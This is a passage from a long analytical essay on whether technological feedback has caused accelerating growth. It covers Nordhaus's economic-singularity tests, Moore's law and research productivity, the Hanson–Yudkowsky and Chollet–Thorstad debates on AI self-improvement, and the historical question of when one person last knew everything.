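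Output could still accelerate if machines took over the role that extra people used to play. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist Nordhaus (2015) worked out what this would look like and checked it against American data. He thinks the outcome depends on how easily businesses can replace other inputs, mainly labour, with "information capital" such as computers and software. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, businesses buy so much more information capital as it gets cheaper that its share of their costs grows. If it is below 1, that share shrinks, and labour limits output however good the computers are.

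In his model, output grows as follows, with S for capital's share of income:

growth of output = S × (growth of capital's productivity + growth of capital) + (1 − S) × growth of labour

Part of each year's output goes into new capital, so when output grows faster, capital does too. Suppose the number of workers is constant and capital's productivity rises by 10% a year. Output growth would settle at about 4.3% a year if S stayed at 0.3, and at 40% if S stayed at 0.8. With an elasticity above 1, S keeps rising towards 1, and growth speeds up with it. In a simulation Nordhaus ran with an elasticity of 1.25, growth went off his chart after about 70 years. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes that growth speeds up even though the rate of innovation never changes.

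Output in this model never becomes infinite at a finite date, so it has no singularity in von Foerster's sense. Nordhaus instead counts an economy as having reached the singularity when it grows by more than 20% a year. (A later model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) does reach infinity at a finite date, because data and capital build each other up.)

Nordhaus ran seven tests, and the American economy passed two of them.

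| What should happen before an explosion | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on industries that improve quickly | Shifts in spending slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 points a year | Failed |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight downward trend | Failed |
| Capital takes a growing share of income | Rose by nearly 0.5 points a year after 2000 | Passed |
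| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at an increasing rate | Fell by 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% a year from 2000 to 2012 | Failed |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Grew more slowly than output from 1960 to 2012 | Failed |
| Information capital becomes a growing share of all capital | Software and research grew, but the share of computers fell after 1990 | Passed |
| Wages grow faster | Growth fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% from 2000 to 2013 | Failed |

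Even the two tests that were passed imply that the singularity is a long way off. In the simulation, growth reaches 20% when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. The actual share was about 40%, and Nordhaus's straight-line projection has it reaching 80% in about 2100. He called the exercise "primitive", and the date may well be too late, since the share rises faster and faster in his own model.

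Some economists think official statistics miss much of what digital technology produces, especially free services. Nordhaus replied that businesses bought 77% of information technology, so most of its benefits should show up in their measured output. He valued the time people spent on personal internet use in 2015 at about 0.7% of national output. Including it would raise annual productivity growth since 1995 by only about 0.04 percentage points.

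### The evidence since 2015

Nordhaus (2021) published a revised version of the paper in a journal, using six tests, and again concluded that the singularity was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since taken up the idea, using 12 indicators for the United States. In its 1 July 2026 update, the lab rated the evidence for explosive growth as strong on two indicators, mild on four and neutral on six, and found "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

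Capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital received the two strong ratings. These are much the same measures that passed in 2015. Output growth and productivity growth were both rated neutral. Real interest rates, electricity generation and two other measures of information capital received the mild ratings.

The lab rates each indicator by comparing it with simulations in which the underlying trend stops at its 2010 level, so an indicator can count as strong evidence just by continuing to rise as it did before 2010. In its notes, the lab describes both of these indicators as long upward trends that have continued. They fit a slow move towards an economy based on information capital, but they don't show that the move has sped up.

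The lab also dropped Nordhaus's test of capital relative to output. In an explosion, output per unit of capital might keep growing, so the ratio could fall instead of rising. If so, the economy's failure on that test in 2015 is weak evidence against an explosion. Its failure on the productivity test is harder to dismiss, because explosive growth would eventually have to show up in productivity.

People who expect an acceleration have had one hopeful sign. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% over the previous decade, Fortune (2026) reported. One good year can easily be noise, and his lab still saw no break in labour productivity growth that July. Growth of 2.7% a year is also far below Nordhaus's 20%, and even if it lasted, output per hour would take about 26 years to double.

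Economists also disagree about whether explosive growth is possible in theory. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews models in which the tasks that are hardest to improve hold back the whole economy, as fitting and testing did in the workshop example. It also describes a model in which growth can still explode if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

This weakens the claim that decades of feedback have already carried civilisation past a threshold. Only the population loop measurably followed a singular curve for many centuries, and it began to fail in the late 1960s, just as the "last several decades" were beginning. In the data since then, neither population nor output has returned to that kind of acceleration.

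Technical progress continued after the loop failed, perhaps because more people still produce more ideas. In Kremer's simplest model, if population stops growing, technology keeps improving at a constant percentage rate, so its growth is exponential rather than hyperbolic. If feedback has strengthened since the 1960s, it must be because of better tools rather than population growth, as it was before.

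## Computers used to design better computers

Computer chips are the clearest case of a tool that helps people make better tools of the same kind. For about fifty years, engineers have designed each generation of chips on computers that contain earlier ones. If this kind of self-improvement has sped up anywhere since the 1960s, it should have sped up in chips.

Progress in chips is also unusually easy to measure. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years. "Moore's law" usually refers to this slower pace, which chipmakers worked hard to maintain.

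### How chipmaking improved

All three kinds of technological feedback appear in the history of chips. Streamlining happens mostly in the factory. Chipmakers print hundreds of chips on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and dust or a slight misalignment ruins some of them. The share that work is called the yield. If a wafer costs $5,000 to process and holds 500 chips, raising the yield from 40% to 80% cuts the cost of each working chip from $25 to $12.50, with the same design and machines.

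Between 1974 and 1992, the cost of memory chips fell by about 20% each time a manufacturer doubled its total output to date. At that rate, ten doublings cut the cost by almost 90%. But yield, the share of chips that work, can't rise above 100%, so a factory that has reached 80% can get at most 25% more working chips by improving it. Larger gains require a new generation of chips.

Designers have also had to work around bottlenecks. Until about 2004, they sped up processors mainly by raising the clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second. By then the fastest processors were producing too much heat. Intel cancelled its next high-speed design in May 2004, and a year later it began selling chips with two processor cores working in parallel. Extra cores help only with work that a program can divide up. If a tenth of a job has to run in sequence, no number of cores can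 make the whole job more than ten times faster.

The switch to extreme ultraviolet light took much longer. Chipmakers use light to print circuit patterns, and its wavelength limits how fine the patterns can be. Researchers began working on extreme ultraviolet printing in the 1980s, but factories did not use it for mass production until 2019. Much of the delay came from physical problems, such as making a bright enough light source, and faster computers were of limited help with these.

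Design software is the most direct form of feedback. Engineers drew the layout of Intel's first microprocessor by hand in 1971, when it had about 2,300 transistors. In 1973 researchers at Berkeley released SPICE, a program that simulates a circuit before anyone builds it. From the late 1980s, engineers could describe what a circuit should do and let software choose the logic gates. Today's chips have billions of transistors, too many for anyone to design without a computer.

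Better chips also run this design software better, but no runaway improvement followed, as *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out. In the 1998 debate on Vinge, Robin Hanson suggested that computers had been making engineers much "smarter" for decades, but design tasks had been getting harder at the same time, so Moore's law had not sped up.

Whether self-improvement speeds up depends on how quickly each step gets harder. Suppose an engineer spends a year becoming 1% better at improving her own abilities, then starts on the next 1%. If every step is equally hard, each takes slightly less time than the one before, and she completes infinitely many steps in 101 years. If each step is 1% harder than the last, every step takes a full year and her growth never speeds up, and if each is 2% harder, she slows down.

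Hanson expected improvements to get harder, since people tend to make the easiest ones first. He compared this to schooling, where students learn the most valuable ideas early and later years add less.

### Eighteen times the research effort

Hanson did not measure how much harder the tasks had become. Four economists later did, in a study of whether research still achieves as much as it used to. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

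growth rate = research productivity × research effort

From 1971 to 2014, the density of transistors on chips kept doubling about every two years, while research effort rose about eighteenfold. Since the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity must have fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. That is a fall of about 6.7% a year (ln 18 ≈ 2.89, divided by 43 years), which halves productivity roughly every ten years.

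Bloom and colleagues measured research effort from spending rather than by counting researchers. They added up research spending at chip companies and their equipment suppliers. For companies that also made other things, they used patents to estimate how much of the research concerned chips. They then divided the total by the wages of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

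This method has weaknesses. Companies also spent research money on making chips use less power or do new jobs, and density reflects little of that work. Rival companies may have solved the same problems separately, which would lower measured productivity even if ideas were no harder to find. Company accounts may miss early research at universities and government laboratories, which would exaggerate the rise in effort.

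The true increase could well be smaller than eighteenfold, but these problems would have to be very large to eliminate it. If all of the research in 1971 concerned density but only a third of it did in 2014, effort would still have risen sixfold.

The measure of output makes a much bigger difference. Bloom and colleagues use percentage growth, so going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 counts the same as going from 1 billion to 2 billion. Over 43 years, a doubling every two years multiplies density by about 3 million. If output is instead the number of transistors added each year, output per researcher rose about 165,000-fold.

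Neither measure is wrong, but percentage growth is the right one for asking whether feedback makes growth speed up. It also allows a rough estimate of b in the growth equation dx/dt = a x^(1+b). Productivity fell by a factor of 18 while density rose by a factor of 3 million, so for a fixed amount of research effort

b = −ln(18) / ln(3,000,000) ≈ −0.19

This figure already includes the help from better computers, because researchers in 2014 had far better machines than researchers in 1971. The tools helped, but the problems got harder faster than the tools improved. The equation implies that density would have risen about 1,100-fold by 2014, instead of 3 million-fold, if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level. This estimate assumes that difficulty depends only on how dense chips already are, which is surely too simple.

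More research kept Moore's law going, and chip sales largely paid for it. Better chips attracted new buyers, and by 2014 worldwide sales had reached about $336 billion a year. This is also a feedback loop, but it works through the market as well as through design tools. It resembles Kremer's population model, in which better technology supported more people and more people had more ideas. Both loops depend on adding people, and chip research can't employ an ever larger share of the workforce.

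### Why Engelbart's tools did not run away

The chip industry is made up of many competing firms. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a small team might do better by using its own inventions to make better inventions. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which improves a set of tools by using them on one another until it overtakes the rest of the world. He then asked why the closest real attempt had not done so.

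Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed in 1962 that computers could raise people's ability to solve problems. The Doug Engelbart Institute calls his plan a "bootstrapping strategy" because his researchers immediately used each new tool in their own work. In 1968 he showed about 1,000 computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing.

Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded in *Friendly Teams* that the tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. He doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few key insights.

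In the same exchange, which Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later published as a book, Hanson observed that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, at most three had ever changed the growth rate of the world economy. He saw no reason to expect more from a small team of AI systems than from a small team of people with excellent tools.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have pulled far ahead of the rest of the world, but he gave a different reason. A word processor makes it easier to move text around, but it does little for the hard part of writing, which is thinking of something good to say. If Engelbart expected a 20% gain in productivity but had overestimated the importance of typing and editing tenfold, the real gain would be 2%.

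The team also depended on the outside world for most of its progress, including its computers. Yudkowsky calculated that if a team creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making the team 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. He also imagined a first gain of 50% that leads to a further gain of 10%, and then one of 1%. Together these gains come to about 67%, with almost no improvement after that.

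Hanson and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons about AI. Yudkowsky thought an AI that could rewrite its own methods of thinking would be different, because it would improve the thinking itself, which Engelbart's tools didn't change. Hanson expected such an AI to need many small insights, as everyone else does. Engelbart's history can't settle the disagreement, because none of his tools could think. It's also a single case, and a better-funded team might have gone further.

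One reader of the exchange came close to stating the gradual claim, writing that Engelbart had more or less succeeded, except that the self-improving system was civilisation as a whole. The reader added that nobody could lay out the next processor without using the current ones, and that the internet connected the people who did the work. Yudkowsky answered that humanity is indeed growing explosively compared with the rest of the biosphere, but he wanted to reserve "FOOM", his word for a runaway, for things that go very fast relative to the observer.

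The chip data show that chipmakers depend on earlier chips more than they did in 1971. But chip progress is not speeding up, because it continues at a constant percentage rate and needs ever more researchers to sustain it.

### Do diminishing returns rule out a runaway?

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that chips are typical of research in general. In *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012), he argued that science progresses roughly linearly even though the number of scientists and the power of their computers have grown exponentially. By his estimate, computers had become about a million times faster since 1960, while the stock of good algorithms had become only a few times better.

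To explain this, he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each had a random value and required a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrived one at a time, and each made the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that required no more than 100 points of effort in total. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher's discoveries were worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246.

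Much of this follows from the model's assumptions that the supply of discoveries is fixed and that researchers know what each one is worth before they make it. Chollet answered the objection about fixed supply by arguing that founding a new field also gets harder with time. He admitted that he had no data for his model and told readers to treat it as something from a random blog.

He then applied the same reasoning to an AI that improves itself. If each discovery is worth half as much as the one before, the total value is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which never exceeds 2. The AI's speed therefore levels off, and because its discoveries keep shrinking, its progress slows toward zero. Chollet acknowledged that growth could be exponential for a while if there were enough large discoveries left to make.

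Whether progress looks linear depends partly on the scale. If chip density doubles every two years, the number of doublings grows linearly. Chollet treats faster computers as a resource for science and measures progress by understanding, which has no agreed unit.

Chollet has also accepted part of the gradual claim. In a later essay, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he says that "recursive intelligence expansion is already happening", at the level of civilisation and at a roughly linear pace. He denies that this feedback leads to a runaway, but Crivello thinks civilisation is already growing exponentially.

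Yudkowsky answered the later essay in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it went from knowing only the rules to playing far better than any human, even though people had studied the game for many centuries. This shows that slow human progress on a problem doesn't prove that machines would progress slowly too. But a program can find out who won a game of Go almost instantly, while an engineer testing a new way to make transistors has to wait for a factory to produce them.

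In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case against runaway improvement. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. He accepts that AI might avoid one cause of falling productivity, the growing amount that a human researcher has to learn. But he argues that the rest of the difficulty lies in the problem itself, so AI researchers would face it too.

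Thorstad adds that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, and that physical limits eventually become bottlenecks. Packing more transistors into a chip makes it harder to cool, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Thorstad also uses Moore's law to dispute the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 argument that self-improving AI could grow hyperbolically. Bostrom supposed that computing had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant design effort, so an AI that added its own growing effort would speed up progress. Thorstad objects that design effort rose eighteenfold.

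The objection is correct, but it does less damage than it seems to. The estimate of b made earlier gives

growth rate = c × E × x^(−0.19)

where E is research effort, x is chip density and c is a constant. With E fixed, growth slows down. But suppose AI systems do the research, and doubling the density of chips doubles the amount of research they can do. E then rises in proportion to x, and the growth rate is proportional to x^0.81. That is hyperbolic growth, even though ideas are getting harder to find exactly as fast as Bloom and colleagues measured. To keep growth from slowing, effort only has to rise by about 14% with each doubling of density.

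Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research group Epoch AI, wrote in a discussion of Thorstad and Harris's *Summary* (2024) that standard economic models already include strong diminishing returns. He said the models still produce hyperbolic growth if AI can do most useful work and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. He had given them as one of five reasons for doubt, and he wanted strong positive evidence to outweigh those reasons.

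Thorstad's better argument is that computers don't become more capable in step with their hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022. But while computing power grew exponentially, performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting improved only linearly. If the ability to design chips rises this slowly, E can't keep up with the growing difficulty for long. A post from Princeton's CITP, a centre for technology policy, shows that if designing machines is like playing chess, growth in machine intelligence would be "barely more than linear".

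Nobody knows whether it is. Chess ratings are also a questionable measure, because the expected odds of winning grow exponentially when ratings rise linearly, with each extra 400 points multiplying a player's odds by ten.

A more recent reply to Thorstad's argument focuses on software, which can improve without new factories. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, and that this efficiency has probably grown faster than the research effort behind it. If so, AI systems that took over all of this research could speed it up further even without better chips, although they would still need time and computing power for experiments.

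According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time needed for each round of the feedback loop rapidly shrinks towards zero. This is a serious obstacle for chips. Designing a new chip usually takes years, as does building a new factory, and a wafer spends about three months in production.

All of this concerns a loop in which machines do the research. From 1971 to 2014, people did the research, and better chips did not automatically produce more researchers. The possibility that such a loop could run away in the future is therefore not evidence that one already has.

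### AI in chip design

AI has started to take over some of this design work. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had simplified part of a Google AI chip. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to computer code and automatic tests pick out the best. The system found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. The engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked without those bits, and Google included the change in a forthcoming chip.

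This is literally feedback, since Google runs its language models on chips of the same family. But the gain was small, and ordinary design software independently found the same saving at a later stage, so the finished chip may not have been any better for it.

OpenAI reported larger savings in area that October on a chip it was designing with Broadcom. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that its models had greatly shrunk some components that people had already optimised. He didn't think the models had found anything that human designers couldn't have. He said the experts often had the same idea on their lists but would have needed another month to get to it.

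Both are examples of streamlining, and AI models have become much more capable since then. But faster design doesn't speed up manufacturing and testing, which would then become the bottleneck.

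## The last person to know everything

No engineer understands every part of a modern processor. This is a sign that civilisation has crossed a threshold only if one person could once master everything. A common choice for that time is around 1800, when a few scholars were reputed to have mastered all the learned knowledge of their day.

Many people have been called the last person to know everything, at very different dates. The historian Peter Burke points out in Engelsberg Ideas' *The polymath in the age of specialisation* that four books are titled *The Last Man Who Knew Everything*, each about a different man: the German Jesuit Athanasius Kircher, who died in 1680, the English physician Thomas Young, the American anatomist Joseph Leidy and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi, who died in 1954. The Critic's *Slow death of the know-it-all* (2021), a review of Burke's later book on polymaths,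 describes a race to finish last in which people keep announcing the result before the final runner is in sight. Burke dismisses the question of who was last as myth-making, according to Prospect's *The polymath myth* (2020).

Still, anyone who prefers 1800 as the date can point to Young and two Germans of his generation, the naturalist Alexander von Humboldt and the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel.

### Young, Humboldt and Hegel

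Young (1773–1829) has the strongest claim of the three. He earned his living as a London doctor. He passed light through two narrow slits and showed that it behaves as a wave. He explained how the eye focuses, and engineers still use his measure of elasticity. He also compared about 400 languages, gave the Indo-European family its name and made some of the first real progress on Egyptian hieroglyphs. Robinson writes in his biography *The Last Man Who Knew Everything* (2006) that Young gave a course of lectures on nearly all of known science before he was thirty. Young also wrote 63 articles for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, 46 of them biographical, according to American Scientist (2006).

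But specialists overtook Young in some of these subjects. Jean-François Champollion, who concentrated on Egypt, deciphered the hieroglyphs in 1822, after Young had let other interests distract him. In an 1827 letter to Young, the Italian scholar Amedeo Peyron praised his genius but said that Young moved between sciences so often that he left mistakes in his books. Young also worked out a formula for death rates that had about twenty constants and was too complicated for insurers to use.

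Young didn't think of himself as someone who knew everything. In an autobiographical sketch that Robinson quotes, he wrote that the mind gains more from "going a little beyond the rudiments" of many subjects than from spending the same hours on one. But he doubted that other people should copy his plan of study, and thought he had spent years on fairly unprofitable pursuits.

The physicist Lord Rayleigh came close to giving Young the title in 1899. At the end of a lecture on Young's work, he admitted he might have made it sound as if Young knew everything. To correct this, he quoted a passage from Young's 1807 book that denied any immediate connection between electricity and magnetism. Hans Christian Ørsted found one in 1820. Robinson uses the phrase as his book's title but warns that it "should hardly be taken literally". He ends the book by saying that Young came close to deserving it.

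Humboldt (1769–1859) made original contributions to geography, geology, botany, zoology, anatomy and astronomy, and also wrote about archaeology and population. His title is recent too. Geography Education's *Man of the world* (2015) quotes The Economist, which called him "the last great polymath" in a scientific world that was dividing into specialisms. *The most influential scientist you may never have heard of* (Gunderman, 2014) notes that people sometimes call Humboldt the last Renaissance man.

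In old age Humboldt tried to describe the whole physical universe in *Cosmos*, and he asked many specialists for facts and corrections. The first volume came out in 1845, and the fifth was unfinished when he died. The editors' introduction to Humboldt's *Excerpts from Cosmos* presents the work as one of the last attempts to express the unity of all scholarly and scientific knowledge. But its subject is nature, so a reader could know all of it and still know little law, theology or medicine.

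Scientists of the next generation found it hard to say what Humboldt had mastered. *Building Humboldt's Legacy* (Phillips, 2001) describes how eight of them divided up his scientific work by subject for a scholarly biography in 1872, and only the geographer treated him as a founder of his field. In 1883 the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond said that Humboldt had lacked a grasp of mathematical physics, which du Bois-Reymond considered the summit of science. Speakers at the memorials tended to judge Humboldt by their own specialties, so this criticism partly reflects du Bois-Reymond's interests, but mathematical physics is still a large gap for someone who supposedly knew everything.

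In 1997 the philosopher Tom Rockmore suggested that Hegel (1770–1831) was perhaps the last person to know everything of value in his day. Hegel wrote or lectured on logic, nature, law, history, art and religion, and he published an encyclopaedia of philosophy that covered most of them. His science was weaker. In a dissertation of 1801 he discussed a number series for the distances of the planets that required no planet between Mars and Jupiter, where Giuseppe Piazzi had discovered Ceres on 1 January that year. Hegel also sided with Goethe against Newton on the nature of colour. The words "of value" leave room for such mistakes, but they make Rockmore's claim depend on who decides what has value.

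So the claims made for these men come mostly from later admirers, and in each case a contemporary knew some subject much better. The men show that one person could contribute to many fields around 1800, and others continued to do so after them. Burke counts anyone who has mastered several academic disciplines as a polymath, and Robinson notes that about half of the 500 on Burke's list of Western polymaths since 1400 came after Young.

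Burke does see signs that polymaths are dying out. In his Engelsberg Ideas essay, first published in 2018, he could not think of any born after the 1950s. He blames heavier teaching loads and the loss of comfortable posts for librarians, as well as the growth of knowledge. But scholars often become famous late in life, and someone born in 1970 was still under fifty in 2018.

### Complaints of too many books

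Scholars complained of having too much to read long before 1800, which casts doubt on the idea that one person could master all learning at that date. The Harvard historian Ann Blair traces these complaints back to antiquity in *Too Much to Know* (2010). In the first century Seneca warned that a large number of books distracts the reader. In about 1255 the Dominican friar Vincent of Beauvais gave the multitude of books, the shortness of time and the weakness of memory as reasons for compiling a huge encyclopaedia of extracts.

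Printing made the problem worse. In 1545 the Swiss naturalist Conrad Gessner published a catalogue of about 10,000 works in Latin, Greek and Hebrew, and complained of a harmful abundance of books. If the works averaged 100 pages, they came to a million pages, twice the 500,000 that one person might read in a lifetime. Gessner left out works in modern European languages, and he had no access to most of what people had written in China, India or the Islamic world.

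Complaints about the number of books multiplied in the seventeenth century, according to Burke. The Oxford scholar Robert Burton wrote in 1621 of a "vast Chaos and confusion of Bookes", and even Leibniz, another candidate for last universal scholar, called the growing heap horrible. Travellers were also bringing back new facts. The ancient physician Dioscorides had described about 500 species of plants. Caspar Bauhin described 6,000 in 1623, and John Ray described 18,000 by 1682, so the number a botanist might have to know tripled in 59 years.

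By the middle of the eighteenth century, people who wanted to record all knowledge worked in teams. Denis Diderot wrote several hundred articles for the French *Encyclopédie*, on subjects from acoustics to the crafts, but he needed nearly 140 other contributors for the rest.

Gessner's catalogue and Diderot's contributors support the same conclusion as the scholars' complaints about too many books. The complaints alone would be weaker evidence, since scholars may complain because most of the books are bad, or because they expect to read more than their grandparents did.

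Burke describes three crises of knowledge, in the seventeenth century, the nineteenth century and the present. Each followed a change in communication, such as printing or the steam press, and each led to more specialisation. In all three, people felt there was suddenly too much to know. This resembles Kevin Kelly's mirage, which moves with the observer. So the feeling of overload can't show which of the three, if any, was the real threshold.

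### A reader's sum

The scientific literature is easier to measure than learning as a whole. In *Science Since Babylon* (1961), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price estimated that there were about ten scientific journals in 1750 and that the number had grown tenfold every fifty years since, which gives about 10,000 by 1900. At that rate, the number doubles about every 15 years.

Price counted journals founded, including many that later closed, so his totals are too high. His doubling time has held up fairly well, though. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2021) combined four large publication databases going back to the beginnings of modern science. They found average growth of 4.1% a year, which doubles the number of publications every 17.3 years.

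A scientist who read ten papers every day would read 3,650 a year. The US National Science Foundation counted about 3.3 million science and engineering articles published in 2022, which would take her about 904 years to read. In a fifty-year career she would read 182,500 papers, about as many as the world now publishes in three weeks. At 4.1% annual growth, the increase in papers from one year to the next would take her another 37 years to read.

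The same figures give a rough date for when such a reader fell behind. Going from 3,650 papers a year to 3.3 million takes about 9.8 doublings. If each doubling took 17.3 years, journals passed her limit in about 1852. If each took Price's 15 years, they passed it in about 1875. Growth was uneven, so these dates could easily be wrong by decades. Price's figure of 100 journals in 1800 suggests that she fell behind sooner, because at 35 papers each they would already have printed 3,500 that year, just under her limit.

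A person who read several languages, could get every journal and did little else might just have kept up with new scientific papers around 1800, but could not have by 1900. This is the best support for the idea that something changed around 1800. But keeping up with new papers is much less than mastering all learning, because it leaves out the books that already existed, and a person can read a paper without understanding it.

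Paper counts also exaggerate how much there is to learn. Many papers repeat one another or turn out to be wrong, and a good theory can replace many separate observations. A physics student today learns Newton's mechanics in a few months without reading Newton's own book, and can then solve problems that once took separate papers. Such theories help less in subjects like botany, where nobody can derive one species from another.

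### Making things takes more than one person

Scholars were only ever responsible for part of human knowledge. In 1800 most people worked with their hands, and they knew a great deal that Young did not. Reading every book in Europe would not have taught him to build a ship. In his foreword to Robinson's book, the astronomer Martin Rees notes that craftsmen had been improving ships, bridges and cathedrals for centuries, and that engineers improved the steam engine before there was a science of thermodynamics.

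Friedrich Hayek explained why books could never hold all of this knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), a paper about whether a central planner could run an economy. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place. A shipping agent, for instance, makes a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. This knowledge goes out of date within days, and thousands of people each have a small part of it. If Hayek is right, nobody knew everything in 1800 or at any earlier time when people traded.

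Leonard Read, who founded an American organisation that promotes free markets, wrote *I, Pencil* (1958) in the voice of a pencil. He claims that no single person knows how to make one. Loggers cut the cedar in California and Oregon, miners dig the graphite in what is now Sri Lanka, and other people make the saws, the ships and the loggers' coffee. The president of the pencil company doesn't know how to do most of these jobs.

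Whether Read is right depends on what counts as making a pencil. The writer Henry David Thoreau knew the whole process in his family's pencil workshop in the 1840s, and he improved it. But other people made his tools and supplied his materials. If making a pencil includes making everything used to make it, the task has no clear end.

Thomas Thwaites, a design student in London, tried to do something similar with a toaster. He describes the attempt in *The Toaster Project* (2011). He bought the cheapest toaster he could find, for just under £4, took it apart and found about 400 parts made from more than 100 materials. He decided to use only five: steel, copper, nickel, mica and plastic.

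He collected iron ore from an old mine in the west of England and smelted it in a home-made furnace, with a leaf blower to supply the air. The metal broke when he hammered it, so he tried again with a small amount in a microwave oven, which worked better. He got copper from the water in a Welsh mine and dug mica out of a Scottish hillside. BP would not help him collect crude oil for the plastic, and the plastic he made from potato starch cracked, so he melted down plastic waste instead. He got the nickel by melting Canadian coins.

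The toaster took him nine months and cost £1,187.54, about 300 times the price of the original. When he plugged it into the mains, it heated up for about five seconds and then the element began to melt.

Thwaites's toaster project shows how much work goes into a cheap object, and he fell short even with a microwave oven, expert advice and other people's scrap. It is weaker evidence about the limits of one mind, because he also lacked time, money and training in metalwork. A skilled metallurgist might build a working toaster if she could spend twenty years, or half her career, on it.

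In *Why Information Grows* (2015), César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies economies, uses the term "personbyte" for the most knowledge and know-how that one person can hold. If a product needs more than one personbyte, a group has to make it and divide the know-how among its members. Hidalgo thinks this explains why industries are hard to move to new countries. Most know-how comes from practice, often alongside people who already have it, so a poor country can't get an aircraft industry by buying the manuals.

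The idea is useful, but nobody has measured a personbyte. People differ in how much they can learn, and a good tool or a clear textbook lets the same person do more. Without a measurement, researchers can't calculate how many personbytes a toaster needs or say when a product first needed more than one personbyte.

### What a group can know

People deal with these limits through distributed knowledge, as Boeing's engineers do. In the 1998 debate, Robin Hanson used this to argue against Vernor Vinge, who had suggested that computer programs would eventually stop getting more complex without superhuman minds. Hanson granted that each person may have a limit to the complexity they can handle, but he thought humanity as a whole has none. Groups already understand things that no member understands, and they run systems too complex for any one person. He therefore saw no reason for individual limits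 to stop progress.

Toasters, like the Boeing 747, support his point. Nobody could make all of a toaster's parts alone, yet shops sell working toasters for £4.

But Hanson's examples show only that groups can go well beyond individuals, not that groups have no limit. Dividing knowledge among more people makes coordination harder. A team of 5 has 10 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, and a team of 50 has 1,225. Managers reduce this number by splitting the team into departments, but then each department knows less about what the others are doing.

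Groups can also forget. American factories made Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, until the late 1980s. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that when the government wanted more of it in the 2000s, officials found that the factories had kept few records and nearly all of the experts had retired or left. After years of delay, engineers worked out how to make it again. One problem was that an impurity in the original ingredients turned out to be essential, which the original workers had not known. The group had lost knowledge because it had not passed it on, rather than losing control of a runaway technology.

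### Three thresholds with different dates

The claim that knowledge has outgrown any single person conflates three thresholds. They concern different kinds of knowledge, and people crossed them at very different times.

| Threshold | Approximate date | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|
| No one can make certain objects alone from raw materials | By 1300 BC for some bronze, and by 1776 for ordinary clothes | Bronze Age trade in metals; Adam Smith's account of a labourer's coat |
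| No one knows all learning | By about 1550 | Gessner's catalogue of about 10,000 works |
| No one knows the whole of one large field | About 1900 to 1970, depending on the field | Growth in the number of papers |

Making objects is the oldest case. Bronze is mostly copper with some tin, and few places have both. A ship that sank off Turkey in about 1300 BC was carrying roughly ten tonnes of copper and one of tin, so the smiths waiting for it depended on distant miners and sailors. A smith who lived near both ores might have managed alone. In 1776 Adam Smith used a day labourer's rough woollen coat as an example of an object that needed a great many workers, among them shepherds, dyers, weavers, sailors and toolmakers. He wrote this before anyone called Young a universal scholar, and 182 years before Read's pencil.

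The date when one person could last know everything depends on what counts as everything. No one had mastered all that people had written anywhere, even in antiquity, but Thomas Young may still have had a sound general view of European science in 1803. The middle of the sixteenth century is a compromise, because by then there were too many books in Europe's learned languages for one person to read.

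A single field becomes too large much later, and the same calculation can be used to estimate when. A field that produces a tenth of all scientific papers published about 330,000 in 2022, or 90 times what the scientist in the example can read in a year. That is 6.5 doublings, so the field passed her limit in about 1910. A field with a hundredth of all papers passed it in about 1967, and one with a thousandth, at 3,300 papers a year, had not quite reached it in 2022. These dates are only rough, because they assume that every field grew at the same rate and that she has to read every paper.

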